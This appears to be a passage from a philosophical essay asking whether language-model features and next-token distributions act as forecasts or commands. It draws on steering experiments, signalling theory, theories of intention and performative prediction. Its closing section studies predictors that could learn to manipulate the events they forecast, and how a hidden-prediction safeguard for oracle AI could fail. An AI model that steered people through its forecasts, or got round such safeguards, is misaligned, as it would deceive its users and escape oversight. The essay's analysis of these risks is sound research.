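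Liu and Deng also tested the lens by removing features instead of amplifying them, on texts that already activated them strongly. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, removing a feature with a coherent token list changed the logit of its top token by more than removing a similar-sized feature without one. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the features without coherent lists. Removal gives better evidence than amplification that features affect these tokens in ordinary use, because the removed features were already active.

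Other features affect which positions the next attention layer attends to, and may not match any recognisable token. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors, internal vectors that get a model to perform a task, can steer the model even when the lens can't decode them. A list of promoted tokens can therefore leave out most of what a feature does.

### What better steering adds

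Arad and colleagues expected features with high output scores to be better for steering. They had the models continue 50 openings and counted how often tokens from ℓ appeared. Without selecting features, the average was about 0.5–0.6 per text. The average rose to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random made no significant difference. This result partly follows from the definition of the output score, which already measures whether amplifying a feature makes a token from ℓ likely.

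AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model rates whether the steered text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on it, but this compares their selected features with scores that other researchers had published. Their own unselected features already did better than those:

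| Layer of Gemma-2 9B | Published score | Their score without selection | Their score with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

Selection itself therefore accounts for an increase of about 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Prompting the model to include the concept scored above 1.07 at both layers.

Later results are mixed. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and achieved much higher steering scores than those previously published, but the output score contributed only modestly to the improvement. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable gain from the output score in the smaller Gemma-2 2B, though it also used a different judge and a different rule for choosing how strongly to amplify features.

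Liu and colleagues also examined 215 features for which they had reliable descriptions of both what activates the feature and what it promotes. They judged that the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of these features. For example, one feature responded to tourism and promoted "Malibu" and "Kauai", which is easy to understand as part of predicting text, since texts about tourism often go on to name resorts. Judging whether two meanings are the same is partly subjective, and two human raters agreed on the category for only 70% of a smaller sample.

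### The "primary" feature and the "hair" feature

Arad and colleagues illustrate their distinction with two features, amplifying each while the model continues "She saw a". The first is from layer 8, and its top tokens are all forms of "primary". It has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. The researchers saw no steering effect at low and medium strengths. At high strength, the model repeated "school", with an occasional "education" or "primary".

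They interpret this as the model continuing as if the previous word had been "primary". On this interpretation, the feature normally indicates that the word "primary" is in the text, and amplifying it makes later layers predict "school", as they would if the word were really there. The amplification continues after the model writes "school", so the model writes it again.

A researcher who looked only at which tokens rose might have named this feature "say school". That name would accurately describe the effect of strong amplification, but the best explanation of the effect is that the feature describes the text. So descriptive content can promote a token, even when the output looks like the result of a forceful instruction. The tiny output score means that amplification didn't make the tokens in ℓ likely, and "school" wasn't among the top ones. It doesn't mean that the feature has no effect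 on the output.

The second feature, from layer 22, has forms of "hair" as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. The output score implies that when the feature is strongly amplified, the model gives a probability of about 0.81 to a single token from ℓ, presumably a form of "hair", immediately after "In my experience,". At a well-chosen strength, the model continued "She saw a" by describing a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". At high strength, it wrote "hair" repeatedly.

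Promoting "hair" at each token could produce much the same fluent sentence, even though the sentence looks as if the model has taken up hair as a topic and is finding suitable places to mention it. Suppose amplification only adds a fixed amount to the logit of "hair" before every token. Without amplification, the probability of "hair" might be one in 100,000 straight after "She saw a" and one in 50 after "She saw a girl in the crowd, her". These probabilities are invented, but the effect of amplification on them follows from the softmax formula.

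| Amount added to the logit of "hair" | Probability after "She saw a" | Probability after "… in the crowd, her" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 14 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Adding 1 would rarely change the text. Adding 4 still leaves "She saw a hair" very unlikely, but makes "hair" the most probable word once the sentence has reached "her". The word then appears where it fits, because the rest of the model makes it improbable elsewhere. Adding 14 outweighs the rest of the model and could easily start a loop. A constant addition can thus have no effect, produce fluent text about hair, or produce "hair hair hair", depending only on its size. The topic persists because the researchers apply the amplification again for each new token.

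The token promotion measured in this calculation doesn't explain why the girl appeared. At low strength, the sentence was about a woman in the distance dressed in black, and the change to a girl in a crowd came before any mention of hair. The girl may have been chance, because the program was sampling at random. It is also possible that the model was preparing a place for the word "hair", which someone could take as a sign that it was pursuing a topic. Researchers have found features for words that a model will write several tokens later. Alternatively, the feature may act through later layers to promote words that often appear in descriptions of people's looks. Its effect would then be broader than its token list suggests, but this wouldn't show whether the feature predicts such a description or aims at one.

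The loop at high strength isn't good evidence against a goal either, because strong amplification may disrupt whatever else the model is doing. A model with the goal of writing a readable passage about hair might still repeat the same word twenty times under that disruption. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model.

### Why the kind of content stays open

The amplification and removal experiments show that many features causally affect the model's output distribution. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to control a model.

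But a feature's causal effect on the output doesn't show whether the feature is part of a forecast or an instruction, because amplifying it should make the promoted token more likely in either case. If the hair feature is part of a forecast, amplifying it after "In my experience," makes the model overestimate how likely "hair" is to come next, and a program that samples from that estimate will write about hair. If the feature is an instruction, amplifying it strengthens the instruction, and the program will also write about hair.

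Using a neutral opening also means testing the feature outside the texts where its accuracy matters. An input score of 0 means that the hair feature's activation never peaked on a token in ℓ. It may peak just before such tokens, after phrases like "long blonde", and a researcher could check this in ordinary text without amplifying the feature. If hair words followed about as often as the model predicted with the feature's help, accuracy would explain why training had kept the feature. If the feature regularly pushed the probability of "hair" above the rate at which the word followed, and nothing else in the model compensated, that would be evidence against the forecasting reading. The output score can't show either pattern, because it doesn't compare the model's probabilities with the words that actually came next.

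## Whether signalling theory counts a token distribution as a command

Measuring what a feature does to the output doesn't settle what kind of content the feature has, partly because it covers only the feature's effects. Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, covers both the situations in which one party sends a signal and the acts with which another party responds. Several philosophers have used it to distinguish commands from reports, and by some of their tests the probabilities a language model produces are commands.

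### One lantern or two

Signalling theory goes back to David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020) that Lewis wanted to defend the idea of conventions of meaning against the philosopher W. V. Quine. He started from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code. In 1775, one lantern in a Boston church steeple meant that British troops were setting out by land, and two meant by sea.

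Chen (2025) sets out the simplest game of this kind in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*. The game has two equally likely states of the world, two signals and two acts. The sender sees the state and chooses a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Guard the road | Guard the shore |
|---|---|---|
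| Troops come by land | 1 | 0 |
| Troops come by sea | 0 | 1 |

The lantern-keeper has four possible strategies: one lantern for land and two for sea, the reverse, always one, or always two. The people watching the steeple also have four, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time. Lewis called the two that always succeed, the familiar code and its reverse, signalling systems.

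The players can arrive at a signalling system without understanding it. In one learning model that Chen describes, the sender has an urn for each state, with a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with a ball for each act. They draw at random, and when the act suits the state, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. Over many rounds, the players can come to draw successful combinations almost every time.

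Once the code is in place, two lanterns correlate as reliably with troops coming by sea as with guarding the shore. We could translate the signal as "they are coming by sea" or as "guard the shore", and nothing in the game favours either translation. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, says that such signals refer to pairs of a state and an act. Lewis called a report a "signal-that", a command a "signal-to", and a signal that we can read either way "neutral".

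To apply the game to a language model, we have to choose a receiver. One candidate is the sampler, the program that draws the next token. The network is then the sender, its final list of probabilities is the signal, and the act is writing a token. The other candidate is the network's later layers, which respond to features that earlier layers activate. Lewis's examples involve separate people, but Martínez and Klein (2016) argue in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* that the framework should apply equally well to signals within one organism.

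### Which side deliberates

Lewis suggested separating commands from reports by who has to deliberate. A signal is a report if the sender passes on what it has seen and the receiver has to work out what to do, and a command if the sender works out what to do and the receiver simply does it. Huttegger gives the example of a doctor, who usually tells patients what to do because they can't make the decision themselves.

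Vervet monkeys may use both reports and commands. When they hear the alarm call for a snake, they stand on two legs and look around before deciding what to do, so Huttegger suggests reading the call as a report. The leopard call usually sends them straight up a tree, which fits a command.

Huttegger built this idea into the game by letting players choose whether to deliberate and making the payoff depend on that choice. In one state, the players earn a payoff only if the sender deliberates, the receiver doesn't, and the act is right. In the other state, the receiver must deliberate instead of the sender. Huttegger simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and every population ended up signalling perfectly, with the right player deliberating in each state. When the players could also earn half the payoff with the wrong one deliberating, about 80% of populations still reached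 this outcome. In the rest, one player always deliberated and the other never did.

Huttegger counts any mechanism that processes information and eventually produces an output as deliberation, so deliberation in this sense doesn't require a mind. He mentions a cell whose reaction to a signal depends on other conditions around it. The test can therefore apply to a language model. The network does a lot of processing to compute its probabilities, while the sampler only draws a random number and looks up which token it falls on. All the deliberation happens in the network, which is the sender, so the final distribution is a command by this test.

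If a token distribution is a command, it is a command to draw tokens in certain proportions, not to say "Rome". When Rome has a probability of 0.71, a sampler that draws Paris has still worked correctly. An engineer would suspect a fault only if, over many draws, Rome came up much more or much less often than 71 times in a hundred. The feature that promotes Rome helps to set these proportions.

Whether a token distribution counts as a command also depends on what kind of receiver the network has. Suppose a weather service announces a 20% chance of rain. A farmer reads the forecast, checks the soil and decides whether to water her fields. On the next farm, a controller turns on the sprinklers whenever the figure is below 30%. By the deliberation test, the figure is a report to the farmer and a command to the controller, although the weather service made one calculation and may not know that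 the controller exists.

If the later layers are the receiver, the test's result depends on the feature. When a feature in the middle of the network becomes active, earlier layers have already processed the text, and later layers process it further using information from other positions. Both sides deliberate in the test's sense, so the feature is neither clearly a report nor clearly a command. Huttegger allows for such cases by treating the difference as a matter of degree. The "primary" feature from Arad and colleagues' experiments is near the reporting end, because later layers apparently had to compute that "school" often follows "primary". A feature in the last layer is near the commanding end, because almost nothing happens after it except adding up the scores and applying softmax.

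This ordering roughly matches the division between input features and output features, which counts in the test's favour. But the test would also classify a pocket calculator's intermediate results as reports to the rest of the circuit, and its final sum as a command to the display. The test measures how much work remains, and in a feed-forward system less always remains towards the end.

Chen summarises two other philosophers' objections to Huttegger's account. Kevin Zollman argues that it misses a difference in the information that reports and commands carry. A report should fully identify the state but leave the act open, and a command should do the reverse. In Huttegger's ideal arrangement, every signal identifies both. The leopard call, for example, is perfectly correlated with both leopards and climbing trees.

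Michael Franke objects that linguists studying an unfamiliar language don't look for its imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated. Chen points out that this objection doesn't straightforwardly apply to animal signals, which Huttegger also wanted to explain. The objection is also weak against using the test on features, because a feature has no grammar for a linguist to examine.

Franke (2012) argues in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* that modelling directives requires norms that evolve together with the meanings of signals. A sergeant's order changes what the soldiers are obliged to do, even if they ignore it. Promoting "Rome" doesn't put the sampler under any comparable obligation to write it. The sampler only has to choose tokens in the proportions the distribution gives, and it would have to do that whatever the network was doing.

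### Information about the state and about the act

Zollman's own test uses a game with one sender and two receivers, who have to do different things. Suppose Ann and Ben work in a restaurant kitchen. When a customer orders fish, Ann should grill and Ben should wash up. When a customer orders steak, Ben should grill and Ann should wash up. The waiter can organise this in two ways using only two words.

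He could call out "fish" or "steak" to both cooks. Each word identifies the order perfectly but doesn't identify an act, because Ann and Ben respond to "fish" differently. Or he could say "grill" to one cook and "wash" to the other. Each word then identifies an act perfectly, but "grill" doesn't reveal the order unless we know who heard it. Zollman counts "fish" and "steak" as indicative, and "grill" and "wash" as imperative. By this definition, an indicative signal carries perfect information about the state and imperfect information about the act, and an imperative signal does the opposite.

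This difference can be measured in bits. The uncertainty about a token is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the information that a signal carries about the token is the uncertainty without the signal minus the average uncertainty that remains with it. Suppose the network sends one of two signals, each half the time. One gives Rome a probability of 0.9 and Paris 0.1, and the other gives Rome 0.1 and Paris 0.9. Suppose also that the network is calibrated, meaning that each word follows in the corpus as often as its probability implies.

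Without the signal, Rome and Paris are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. With either signal, it falls to

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The signal therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the corpus token. If the program samples from the probabilities unchanged, the emitted token has the same probabilities, so the signal carries just as much information about the emitted token. The two amounts are equal and neither is perfect information, so the signal meets neither of Zollman's definitions.

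If the program is changed to always choose the likelier token, the signal determines the emitted token completely, and its information about that token rises to 1 bit. Programs often also have a temperature setting, a number by which they divide every logit before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the odds of 9 to 1 fall to 3 to 1, so the signal carries less information about the emitted token than about the corpus token.

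| What the program does | Bits about the corpus token | Bits about the emitted token |
|---|---|---|
| Scores an existing text | 0.53 | no token emitted |
| Samples at a temperature of 2 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Samples the probabilities as they stand | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Always chooses the likelier token | 0.53 | 1 |

(When the program is generating text, the first column describes what would follow in the corpus after openings like this one.)

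In the last row, the signal meets Zollman's definition of an imperative because it carries perfect information about the act but not about the state. But the network has not changed. If that row showed that the network had a goal of writing "Rome", a user could give it that goal by changing a setting in a different program.

The number of bits also doesn't show whether a signal is wrong, which any account of content needs to explain. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao argue in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that theorists who use these models implicitly rely on a richer idea of content than information alone, especially when false content matters. If a faulty network swapped the two signals, giving Rome 0.9 exactly where Paris follows nine times in ten, its signals would still carry 0.53 bits about the corpus token, because anyone who knew about the swap could predict the token just as well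 from them. But its estimates would be badly wrong, and to say so we need to know what the signals are for, which we can't learn from the number of bits.

The information test works better when later layers are the receiver, because it can then distinguish indicative features from imperative ones within one network. Suppose a feature is active in exactly half of all texts, the ones about Italy, and later layers make "Rome" the likeliest next word in 60% of these texts and 5% of the others. The feature carries 1 bit about the topic but only about 0.28 bits about whether "Rome" is the likeliest next word, so Zollman's definition makes it indicative. A late feature might instead be active in texts on many topics and make "Rome" the likeliest next word whenever it is active, while "Rome" is never the likeliest otherwise. This feature would be imperative, because it would carry perfect information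 about whether "Rome" is the likeliest next word and imperfect information about the topic.

That second result depends on treating the topic as the state. If the state is instead the corpus's next word, the late feature may be very informative about it too. Martínez and Klein's example of pain shows why the choice of state matters. A cut, an overworked muscle and a healing sprain can all hurt, and the main thing they have in common is that the person should protect the affected part. Because the causes vary while the appropriate response stays the same, pain plausibly carries more information about what to do than about what has happened.

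Varied causes are good evidence that a signal is a command only when those causes have no shared outcome that the signal could forecast. The late feature's causes may look varied, since it might be active in an opera review, a story about the Pope and a letter about a holiday, but "Rome" is likely to come next in all three. A forecast of rain can likewise result from an Atlantic front or a summer thunderstorm without being a command.

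### Whether the receiver needs to consult anything else

Natural languages often mark the difference between reports and commands. Chen's game, unlike the other models, tests whether players can learn a code with such a marker.

The sender sees two facts about the world, and the receiver sees a third. The sender's first fact settles whether the receiver's fact matters. If it doesn't, the sender's second fact is enough to determine the best act. If it does, the receiver has to combine the sender's second fact with its own. Each message has two parts, so one part can report the sender's second fact while the other shows whether the receiver needs to consider its own. Chen reads this other part as an imperative marker when the receiver doesn't need to consider its own fact, and as an indicative marker when it does.

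In about a third of the runs of Chen's simulations that ended in perfect coordination, the players learned this code, giving each part of the message its own meaning. In the rest, their codes worked equally well, but at least one part of the message had no fixed meaning by itself.

The sampler needs no information about the world beyond the distribution, and the distribution contains no marker to indicate whether to look further. If the sampler always picks the most likely token, every distribution is sufficient to determine its act and so passes Chen's test for an imperative. If it draws at random, the distribution isn't strictly sufficient, because the act also depends on a random number. It would be odd if replacing a random draw with a fixed rule turned a forecast into a command.

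Later layers could have a marker of this kind. After the word-piece "Colos", for example, the next piece is almost certain to be "seum", whatever the rest of the text is about. A network might contain a feature that stops later layers from using the rest of the text at such points. On Chen's account, we could call this feature an imperative marker, but we could also say it represents that the word is unfinished and its ending is settled.

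Chen acknowledges the same ambiguity in the original game. The supposed imperative marker also tracks the fact that the receiver's information doesn't matter, so all the signalling could be read as indicative. Chen argues only that the imperative reading is also plausible, and suggests that the purely indicative reading would be less attractive if the receiver's decision to look further were an explicit part of the game. The equivalent for a language model would be to show that the feature controls which information later layers use, but this wouldn't settle whether the model was aiming at any particular word.

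Even a signal that is clearly about an action may only describe it. In *Directive Content*, Butlin (2021) asks what makes a representation an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action's value. For example, a restaurant guide with star ratings is about where to eat, but it only rates the restaurants, even if some readers always go to the one with the most stars.

A logit could work in the same way. Someone who thinks the final scores are about the sampler's options rather than the corpus could read a logit of 3 for "Rome" as rating it above a token with a logit of 1. A program that always chose the highest-scoring token would choose the same one whether the scores were ratings or orders. The same goes for a feature inside the network that raises a score. Butlin contrasts a Liberal View of directive content with a Strict View. The Liberal View might be taken as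 the default, but he argues that the case for it is weaker than it first appears. So we can't assume that a signal is an order just because it concerns an action and reliably leads to it.

### Describing and directing at once

Perhaps a token distribution can be both a forecast and a command. Millikan (2002), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, holds that the most primitive representations describe facts and direct behaviour at the same time. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance, for instance, indicates where there is nectar and sends other bees to collect it. On this view, the feature that promotes "Rome" would mean both "Rome comes next here" and "write Rome".

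This seems to suit output features. A feature in the last layer has a fixed effect, as the dance does, and there is no separate stage at which the model consults a goal and decides what to do about a forecast. But Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if Millikan's theory gives any representation both kinds of content, it gives them to every representation. The argument can be put in four steps:

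1. A representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it.
2. The consumer has the function of producing certain effects, and some state of affairs explains why it succeeded in the past.
3. The representation describes that state of affairs.
4. The representation also has the function of getting the consumer to produce those effects, and so it directs the consumer to produce them.

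Artiga's main example is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail when there is danger. Other beavers then hide, which has helped beavers in the past only when danger was approaching. The splash therefore describes danger (the third step) and directs beavers to escape (the fourth). Since the theory requires the first two steps of any representation, every representation must have both kinds of content.

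An obvious response is to restrict directive content to representations with a specific effect. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can lead me to fetch it, lend it to somebody or conclude that Susan has returned it, so it doesn't seem to direct me to do anything in particular. David Papineau and Millikan have both made similar remarks. Artiga replies by imagining that some beavers hide when they hear the splash, some run away and some go to protect the burrow. Under the theory, the splash can still describe danger, but only because all these responses were useful when there was danger. Working out the description requires a definite set of responses, and by the fourth step the splash directs beavers to produce a response in that set.

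This answer seems too quick. A set of responses can help explain what a signal describes even if the signal doesn't direct anyone towards the whole set. "Hide, run away or protect the burrow" is hardly an instruction, and a longer list would be even less like one. Still, Artiga is right to ask for a principled point at which a signal stops having directive content, and the number of possible responses doesn't supply one by itself.

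Millikan rejects Artiga's conclusion, saying that Artiga misunderstands her position and omits parts of her theory that are incompatible with the argument. One could also accept that the two ideas conflict and still keep the pushmi-pullyu representation. Simple creatures adapt their behaviour to their surroundings without combining separate beliefs and goals, and this needs explaining whichever theory of content is correct. On this approach, the descriptive and directive sides of such a representation can't be used separately. If an animal could take "there is food over there" from a signal and use it as a premise in other reasoning, it would instead have an ordinary description joined to an instruction. The pushmi-pullyu idea would then be useful for simple organisms but would explain little about human thought.

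If Artiga is right about what the theory implies, every representation has directive content, including the "primary" feature and a belief about an umbrella. Calling an output feature pushmi-pullyu would then mean only that it is a representation, which is too little to support a claim about goals. Ward, by contrast, holds that directive representation requires a loose coupling to behaviour, which would exclude the simplest cases that Millikan includes.

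Researchers can at least test the stricter version, in which the descriptive and directive sides can't be separated. Suppose a middle-layer feature promotes "Rome" and also helps the model answer whether the letter's writer is going to Italy. The feature isn't pushmi-pullyu in this sense, because the model can use what it describes for a purpose other than promoting "Rome". A last-layer feature could be, since it feeds only into the final scores.

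Even then, we would still need to show what the feature directs. On Millikan's theory, a hen's food call directs chicks to come and eat because their coming and eating helps to explain why hens still make the call. A base model's feature has no similar history connecting it to writing "Rome". Pretraining kept the feature because it made the network's estimates more accurate, so the directive half of its content could be at most "raise the probability of Rome". The content could include "write Rome" only if the word's appearance in the model's own text were part of the reason the feature is there.

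## Predictions that make themselves true

When a language model generates text, its predictions help make themselves true. In the thriller example, the network gives "Kill" a probability of 0.45, so the word appears in about 45 of every hundred stories. A weather forecaster doesn't influence the rain, but a shopper who expects to buy butter influences what ends up in her bag, and we would normally say that she intends to buy it. So someone could accept that the feature contributes to a prediction and still argue that, during generation, such a prediction is an intention.

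### Intention as a kind of belief

In *Intention*, Anscombe compares "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". The grammar is the same, but the first is normally a prediction and the second expresses an intention. The speaker could justify the first by mentioning her nausea, which is evidence that she will be sick. To justify the second, she would mention something attractive about walking, such as the fine weather, which isn't evidence that she will walk.

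By this standard, a base model's estimate is like the remark about being sick, because training has fitted it to the evidence about which word comes next, not to the merits of that word. A prediction can help to cause an event without being an intention. A nervous passenger who is convinced that she will be sick may make herself sick by worrying, but she doesn't intend to.

The philosopher David Velleman treats intention as much closer to prediction. On his view, as Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, an intention is an agent's belief that she will do something because she has that very belief. Suppose I will have soup for lunch if I expect to have soup, and salad if I expect to have salad. Whichever belief I form will be true, even though the two are incompatible, so the facts don't settle which one I should form. Velleman thinks this helps us understand freedom.

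A base model's predictions can also make themselves true during generation. If the program samples from the probabilities unchanged, "Kill" will appear in about ten stories out of a hundred when the model's estimate is 0.10, and in about ninety when it is 0.90. Any estimate would come true, so its truth can't explain why the model gives 0.45.

For a person, Velleman's explanation is desire. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* quotes his definition of intentions as self-fulfilling expectations "motivated by a desire for their fulfillment", which also represent themselves as such. The definition mentions desire because an expectation can fulfill itself without being an intention. An insomniac's expectation that he will lie awake keeps him awake, but he doesn't intend to lie awake, because he doesn't want to.

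A base model makes the estimates it does because training fitted them to the corpus. This explanation includes neither a desire for "Kill" to appear nor a representation of the estimate as the word's cause, and Velleman's definition requires both.

A defender of the objection could propose that the desire is a goal of predicting well. Velleman, in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, says that an agent wants to know what he is doing, and does so mainly by knowing what he is about to do. If I expect to walk home, this desire gives me a motive to walk home, since otherwise I would be doing something I hadn't foreseen. But it can motivate me this way only because I can make my expectation accurate by changing what I do. In pretraining, a model can change its estimate of the next word but not the word itself.

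Other philosophers doubt that intention is a belief at all. Michael Bratman holds that people can intend to do something without believing they will succeed. If he is right, there is even less reason to count a self-fulfilling prediction as an intention.

### Predictions that move the body

Active inference, a theory of the brain, uses predictions to explain how bodies move. In *Predictions not commands*, Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) argue that the brain sends predictions of what the body's own position sensors will report, whereas the usual view is that it sends commands to the muscles.

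Suppose your arm is hanging by your side and your brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm. The mismatch between this prediction and the signals from your arm is a prediction error. Reflexes remove the error by contracting the muscles until the arm is up, though the brain could also remove it by dropping the prediction. As evidence for this account, Adams and colleagues found that the motor system's descending connections are arranged almost exactly like those that carry predictions in the sensory areas.

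The prediction is false when the brain first makes it, because the arm is still down. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, argues that this kind of error makes action possible. The brain has to adjust the incoming signals so that the evidence of a lowered arm doesn't correct the prediction.

In *Embodied Prediction*, the philosopher Andy Clark discusses the claim that predictions can also replace cost functions, which rank outcomes as better or worse. But in a passage quoted in the blog post *Predictive coding and motor control*, he prefers to say that predictions implement motor commands rather than replace them. On this wording, one state can be both a prediction and a command, much like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

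The theory is controversial. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein raises the dark room problem. If an animal's brain only tried to avoid prediction errors, the animal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, where nothing would surprise it. A natural reply is that animals have built-in expectations of being warm and fed, which a dark room would not meet. Klein argues that solutions within predictive architectures either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. He allows that a more abstract version of the theory might avoid the problem, but only as an idealisation that is literally false. *Action Prevents Error* also raises problems for active inference and proposes a different account of action that keeps the rest of the predictive framework.

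Whether or not active inference is true of brains, it shows how a prediction could work as an instruction. If a hungry animal keeps expecting food despite evidence that none is coming, and this expectation sends it out to look for food, then the expectation functions as a desire. An animal that was only forecasting its meals would stop expecting food once it had that evidence.

### Three conditions for a prediction to direct action

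A self-fulfilling prediction has to do more than cause its own fulfilment. The examples so far suggest three conditions:

1. The prediction causes the event it predicts.
2. The system has or keeps the prediction because it causes that event.
3. When the event fails to happen, the system acts to bring it about instead of revising the prediction.

Many familiar cases meet only the requirement about causation. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts his example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that their bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The customers need not want the bank to fail, and one who learned that it was sound would normally drop the belief rather than try to ruin the bank.

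| Prediction | Does it cause its event? | Is it there because it does? | Does a mismatch lead to action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rumour that a bank will fail | Yes | No | No |
| A shopper's intention to buy butter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The predicted arm position in active inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A base model's estimate during generation | Yes, through the sampler | No | No sign of it in ordinary prediction |

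The "yes" for the base model needs a qualification, because the model estimates what follows in texts like those in its corpus, not what this program will write. Suppose the program always chooses the most probable token. If the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.71, that estimate causes the program to write "Rome" every time. An accurate forecast of the program's output would then give "Rome" a probability of 1, but the model still gives it 0.71.

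If a base model gives most of its probability to "Rome" but "Paris" appears in the text instead, the model goes on to mention the Louvre. It treats "Paris" as evidence about the rest of the letter. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained further as an assistant. They asked the models to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then inserted "Haggis is" as the start of the answer. They also inserted these words after a request to describe haggis.

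The assistant was less certain about how to continue when "Haggis is" followed the open request, and the same was true for all eight topics tested. The researchers interpret this as a conflict with a topic the assistant had already settled on. The base model showed the reverse pattern. They suggest that the inserted words narrowed the range of likely continuations, as we would expect if the base model simply updates its forecast. Greater uncertainty alone doesn't show that the assistant is trying to get back to its own topic. Researchers would have to test that by checking whether it returns to its plan.

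### Why a fixed record doesn't reward self-fulfilment

The condition about why a prediction exists depends most on training, and a calculation shows what pretraining leaves out. Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let f(p) be the probability that the event has once the forecast is public. The expected loss is

L(p) = −f(p) log p − (1 − f(p)) log(1 − p)

and its rate of change is

dL/dp = (p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) − f′(p) log(p / (1 − p))

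The term before the minus sign concerns accuracy and is zero when the forecast matches the probability that results from it. The term after the minus sign concerns steering and depends on f′(p), which measures how strongly the event responds to the forecast. When the forecast is above 0.5 and raising it makes the event more likely, this second term rewards a higher forecast, because a near-certain event is easier to predict than a toss-up.

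In pretraining, f′(p) is zero because the next word is already in the text, so the steering part disappears, leaving only accuracy. Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about predictors in general, writing that steering outcomes "yields no advantage on the training data" when the predictor can't influence those data.

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that each struggling bank will suffer a run. If it publishes 0.5, enough customers stay calm that only half of these banks suffer one. If it publishes 0.99, so many customers panic that 99 in a hundred do. Either forecast would be accurate once published. The newspaper also has an archive of similar banks from before it published any forecasts, and half of those banks suffered runs.

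| Forecast | Average loss when readers react to the forecast | Average loss on the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.31 |

If a newspaper tested several predictors on live events and kept the one with the lowest loss, it would choose the one that gives a bank run a probability of 0.99. It would then be using that predictor because its forecasts cause bank runs, even if nobody at the newspaper knew this. On the archive, the same forecast has a much higher loss than a forecast of 0.5, because the archive's banks can't react to it. A base model's corpus is like the archive, since the model's predictions can't change the text in it.

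*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that training on live events doesn't guarantee this result, because it depends on how training uses the score. Ordinary gradient training adjusts the forecast after each event as though the event had been fixed in advance, so it follows only the accuracy part of the formula. On average, it doesn't push a predictor from 0.5 towards 0.99. But methods that compare the total scores of different forecasts can favour the one with the lower loss. These methods include policy gradients, which are common in reward training, and searches over whole training procedures.

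Such methods can also favour inaccurate forecasts. Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.3 plus half of whatever probability the newspaper publishes. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, which has an expected loss of 0.67. If the newspaper publishes 0.82 instead, the true probability becomes 0.71. That forecast is too high, but its expected loss is lower, at about 0.64. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In their simulations of simple cases, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

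### Self-fulfilling predictors in AI safety

AI safety researchers have worried about self-fulfilling predictions for years, because a system that only answers questions looks safer than one that acts. LessWrong's page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about a general-purpose prediction machine and whether it would learn to manipulate the world it predicts. Such a machine can steer people even if nobody designed it to. If people ask it what they will do next and tend to follow the answer, their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next answers become still easier to follow.

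*Predicting perverse donors* argues that a purely predictive AI could influence the world only through people's reactions to its predictions. The extent of its influence would depend on how much predicting unusual outcomes helped bring them about, and on whether the AI could explore well enough to find those outcomes. Pretraining involves no such exploration, because the model gets no data on what would have happened after a different prediction.

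Stuart Armstrong proposed a safeguard for training a predictor on live events. The operators hide a small, random share of the predictions until the events are over, and train the system only on those. This is meant to keep the predictions used in training from influencing the events, as with the newspaper's archive. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Treutlein and Hudson point out that the safeguard could fail. People who want a hidden answer may ask the question again in other words, and the visible answer then influences the event the hidden answer predicts.

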